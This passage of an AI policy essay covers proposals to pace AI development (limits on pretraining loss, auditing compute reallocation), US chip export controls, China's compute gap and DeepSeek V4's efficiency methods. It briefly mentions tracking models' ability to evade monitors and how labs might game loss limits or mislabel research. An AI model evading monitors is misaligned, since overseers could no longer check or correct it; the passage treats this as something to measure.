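Kaplan also thinks a limit would distort the measure. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a lab gives up almost nothing by making that loss look worse. For example, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training and still get an equally good model after RL. Making a model look worse on a broad set of capability tests is riskier, because the lab must either sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming.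 A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but could have trouble with subtler cases, such as a new training objective that a lab had adopted for good reasons.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards RL. They would take smaller pretrained networks and train them much harder on scored tasks, or even move ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. If he is right about the risks of RL, the limit would make models less safe. This objection depends on the evidence from Anthropic's four models, though Christiano's worry about gamed scores also supports it.

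Lorica notes that labs might also use the time to look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that if methods improved threefold during a year under the limit, a lab that then broke the agreement could immediately train as though it had three times the compute. They also worry that someone could steal the unused methods and apply them elsewhere. They still favour the proposal, because a temporary delay provides time and companies could improve a flawed standard later, but they would prefer to limit research into pretraining methods as well. Byrnes would have even more reason to want that, since a limit on loss alone could encourage frontier labs to search for a replacement.

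Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal links this to another of Amodei's suggestions, that a lab should wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. The wait would leave time for testing and slow the feedback loop without limiting what the lab could train.

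### Moving compute away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the research itself. Each company would log all its computing jobs, including who ran them, on which chips and for how long. It would then classify each job by whether it could make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as harmless. Dean and Larsen think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. The most likely ways to cheat are using chips outside the system and mislabelling research.

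In their example, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. That could make the plan easier for a heavily indebted lab to accept, because the chips it moved from research to serving customers would earn money.

The formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of the effect. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the earlier compute. If the amount of research labour stayed the same, methods would improve at 0.30^0.45, or 58%, of the old rate. But AI agents that do such research run on the same restricted chips. If agents did all the research, labour would shrink along with the experiments, and progress would fall to about 30% of the old rate. The more a lab had automated its research, the more a limit like this would slow it down.

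The companies would also end up with many chips that they could switch back to research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI builds up something a lab could later release at once, whether chips, unused methods or finished models.

A limit like this would also affect which research labs continue. Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes AI more capable, even if the same work also makes it safer. A large test of Scientist AI would almost certainly count, because a system that predicts the world better has many other uses. The test would compete with refinements for the remaining 20%, and managers short of compute have usually preferred refinements. Regulators could exempt designs meant to be safe from the start, but labs would then have a reason to describe any new architecture that way.

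## Geopolitics: what China's shortage of chips shows

Americans who oppose slowing AI down often argue that China would catch up. China's labs are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how much compute matters. Their researchers are comparable to those at American labs, but they have far less hardware because the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022. They responded mainly by refining existing methods, and in late 2026 their best models trailed the American frontier by several months. But they also had a lot of American help, so the gap doesn't show what a lab could achieve with scarce compute and no such help.

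### Four years of export controls

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. A year later the US Commerce Department changed the technical limits that determine which chips need one. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027, unless buyers met strict security requirements. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule's new requirements, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the 2023 restriction on Chinese-headquartered companies stayed in force.

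The controls then loosened for a while. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped refusing licences by default for certain chips bound for China and began to review each case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other conditions, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment.

Renting was an even bigger gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad. BIS tried to stop this with a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place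 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries.

### How large the gap is

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

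They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The three buildings already running would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the site has about as much as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or between 3% and 12% allowing for the uncertainty about Horinger alone.

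National totals are harder to estimate. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the ratio at seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One of its main problems is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

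Export controls are one cause of the shortage. Another is that Chinese labs have less money, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even without export controls, Chinese labs would have had much less compute than American ones.

### What DeepSeek did with less

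DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for efficiency, publishes its methods in unusual detail. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than Inkling's and under a tenth of the American legal threshold for frontier models.

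One of V4's main innovations reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. An ordinary transformer stores a set of numbers, called a key-value entry, for every token it has processed, and looks up all of these entries to produce the next token. After a million tokens, each new one requires a million look-ups, and the stored entries take up a lot of memory.

V4 reduces this work in several steps. In some layers, it first merges the entries for each small group of neighbouring tokens into one summary, using learned weights to decide what to keep. A small, cheap part of the network then scores how relevant each summary s is to the current token t:

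$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,h} \cdot K_s)$$

Here q represents the information relevant to the token and K represents what the summary contains, and their product is large when the two match. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and w gives some comparisons more weight than others. The model then runs its full calculation on only the highest-scoring summaries, plus the most recent tokens, which it keeps uncompressed. Other layers merge far more tokens into each summary and use every summary.

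As an invented example, suppose the first kind of layer merges every four tokens into a summary and keeps the best 1,000 summaries. After a million tokens, it would quickly score 250,000 summaries but run the compute-intensive calculation on only 1,000. If the other kind merged every 100 tokens, it would use all 10,000 of its summaries.

DeepSeek estimates that, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the key-value memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. These savings apply to very long texts, such as a coding agent's record of its work, and would be much smaller for a short conversation. The saving in memory is especially useful in China, because memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make.

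A second method keeps chips from waiting for each other. In a large mixture of experts, the experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token to the right chips and collect the results. DeepSeek splits the experts into small batches. While the chips calculate one batch, the network delivers the tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. The network causes no delay if

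$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}}$$

where C is a chip's computing speed, B is its network bandwidth, and the V's are the amounts of calculation and communication that the model requires. For V4-Pro, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 614 trillion operations a second would therefore need a connection of only about 100 gigabytes a second, and a faster one would add little. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary use and up to 1.96 times for work such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

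DeepSeek also stores numbers less precisely. It keeps most of V4's expert weights in 4 bits each, where 16 is common, and most of each key-value entry in 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit weights take up less memory but don't yet make the calculation faster, because existing chips run it at the same speed as with 8-bit weights. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

DeepSeek tested the batching method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the code it published with the report was for Nvidia's. By December 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

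Training on Chinese chips is harder than on Western ones. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the Chinese chips' software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already support large training runs, though probably at a higher cost.

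### How far behind are Chinese models?

DeepSeek's report puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier, because it scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the new restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

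A gap of six to nine months seems a fair estimate for public models in late 2026. DeepSeek's lower figure comes from tests with clear answers, and the report acknowledges that V4-Pro did worse on factual knowledge. The gap between the two countries' best models is probably larger, since OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models they haven't released.

That lag is surprisingly small for so little compute. One estimate based on benchmarks suggests that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. At that rate, a country with a ninth of the compute would need about 15 months to match the leader. If the yearly cut were threefold, the country would need two years. The comparison is crude because neither country puts all its chips into one model, but it suggests that Chinese labs either used their chips unusually well or had help.

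### American chips, models and ideas

Chinese labs did have American help. Parekh writes that they relied on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and trained their own models on the outputs of American ones.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is over five times Horinger's capacity, and Nvidia's chips do more work per watt than Huawei's. The evidence includes trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sends them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures.

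This mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit on the routes through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest AI hardware. Nanos and his co-authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip trade, and they haven't published all their evidence.

Rented compute is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November rule, says that cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the US government either. A Chinese company could also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, according to Nanos and his co-authors.

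Published research also helped DeepSeek, which built V4 on Google's transformer and trained it with the Muon optimiser. Ideas spread from China too, as with the ByteDance experiments that Langford cited.

The next year should provide a clearer test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train other models, just as BIS is restricting rentals. If the lag grows well beyond nine months, American help was probably a large part of China's success. If it doesn't, better methods can make up for more missing compute than most labs assume. The chips Chinese companies already own will make the result harder to interpret for a while.

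### Scarcity led to refinement

All the DeepSeek methods described above are refinements by Sutskever's test, because they save compute, memory or time but do nothing that more hardware couldn't. DeepSeek hopes that processing long texts more efficiently will help it explore "future paradigms like online learning", in which a model keeps learning as it works, but V4 still uses the transformer. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* likewise links the shortage to efficient models, often with weights anyone can download.

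Economic theory helps to explain this. A shortage of chips makes saving compute more valuable, but it also makes a failed experiment a bigger loss. A lab that is behind can copy methods that already work for the leaders, while nobody has yet shown which replacement for the transformer to try.

American labs have far more compute than Chinese labs and, as far as outsiders can tell, also spend most of their research effort on refining existing methods. So neither an abundance nor a shortage of chips seems to be enough by itself to make a lab explore new ones. This evidence is weak, because labs in both countries could be exploring in secret.

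### Governments and other routes to general AI

China's government has openly supported alternatives. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a national effort to build AI that learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-like intelligence. The national government put embodied AI in its annual work report in March 2025. The city's plan for 2025 to 2027 aims for more than 100 key technologies, 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion).

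Many leading Chinese scientists support this. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to general AI: large models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models, and brain emulation. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University criticises language models for computing inefficiently and failing to understand the physical world. Their objections resemble those of LeCun and Sutton.

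But much of this work would keep the current method and add new data and a robot body. China's industry ministry wants robot "brains" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming has said that a language model can serve as a robot's brain. The amount of research is also fairly small. The twelve Chinese institutions that published most on embodied AI between January 2022 and September 2025 had about 200 papers between them, or fewer if some were joint work.

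Hannas and colleagues admit they can't tell how much of this will speed up general AI and how much will just produce better robots. The German research institute MERICS sees economic growth and military power among the motives, and general AI as only a possible benefit. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that Chinese funding plans covered large models and several brain-inspired approaches, but that nobody knew exactly how much China was spending on research.

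The controls probably didn't start this interest. Tsinghua's laboratory for intelligent systems, which the CSET report treats as the origin of embodied AI in China, dates from 1988. So China's support for other routes is better evidence that a government can fund exploration than that a chip shortage causes it.

Western governments also fund exploratory research, but in small amounts. In July 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute each day in the third quarter of 2026. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £42 million programme to make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. The larger American programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to build an AI platform for using scientific datasets, according to the Atlantic Council, so it mostly applies AI to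 science.

### If chips decide the race

If scaling keeps working, whoever has the most chips should have the best AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. It describes one future in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and another in which China is close to the frontier. To bring about the first, Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, action against Chinese labs that distil American models, and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

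This gives labs a national-security reason to scale and governments a reason to help them. American Global Strategies (2026) quotes President Trump's AI Action Plan: "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but considers the lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition. Labs that want more power stations can therefore argue that national defence requires them.

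Anthropic gains commercially from rules that hold back its competitors, but the evidence on compute supports part of its argument. The CFR, an American foreign policy institute, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the country with more chips could run more copies of its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this point, predicting that Chinese models would catch up that year while America kept its lead in total compute.

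Caputo argues that if progress came to depend on new algorithms or data instead of computing power, restrictions on chips would be useless and labs such as DeepSeek could compete on more equal terms.

How a new method would affect America's advantage in compute depends on the method. If America had nine units of compute and China one, and both learned a method that made each unit ten times as effective, America would still have nine times as much effective compute. But China could now reach a dangerous capability that needed five units, so export controls would no longer keep that capability from it. If the method needed very little compute, as Byrnes and the founders of Oak Lab think possible, America's extra chips would matter much less. A method that works better with more compute, as the transformer did, would favour the country with more chips.

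Chinese models already have many American customers, though they don't lead the frontier. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted some, according to a November 2026 report by two Republican House committee chairs, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) adds that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. A lead in chips therefore doesn't guarantee a lead in adoption, and refinement can win customers from labs that spend far more on scaling.

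### Race, diversify or agree

People who want to race China think the United States should use its advantage in chips before that advantage shrinks. Dan Wang wants Americans to overcome their fears of AI so that the country can pull further ahead. If AI systems soon do most AI research, more chips will also mean more researchers, and a small lead could grow quickly.

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, uses the same advantage to argue for slowing down. Parrack argues that America's real strength is having nine times as much compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research, so it could slow work on its most advanced models and still recover quickly. One of several objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies couldn't. If five American labs shared nine units of compute equally and China put its one unit into a single project,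 each American lab would have less than twice as much as China. The argument also fails if the controls fail or if someone discovers a method that makes compute less important.

Hannas and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies watch Chinese research more closely and consider approaches beyond scaling language models. Doing so would hedge against a surprise, and a government has more reason to fund it than a single lab does, because it can count benefits to the whole country. But the government would face a similar spillover problem. If it published a cheap new method, China could use it too, and if it kept the method secret, its own researchers would have trouble building on it.

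People who want an international agreement often want a bigger American lead too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, helps set out a plan for both in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The plan would extend America's lead to gain time and bargaining power, while developing technology that lets distrustful governments verify each other's compliance with an agreement. The IFP proposes that a consortium of government and industry build prototypes of this technology.

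Those aims partly conflict, because China may see a growing American lead as a reason to race harder. Inspectors could check large data centres much more easily than research ideas, so an agreement based on counting chips would work best while advanced AI still needed many of them. Both governments would therefore have reason to fear a laboratory that was close to building advanced AI with far fewer chips.
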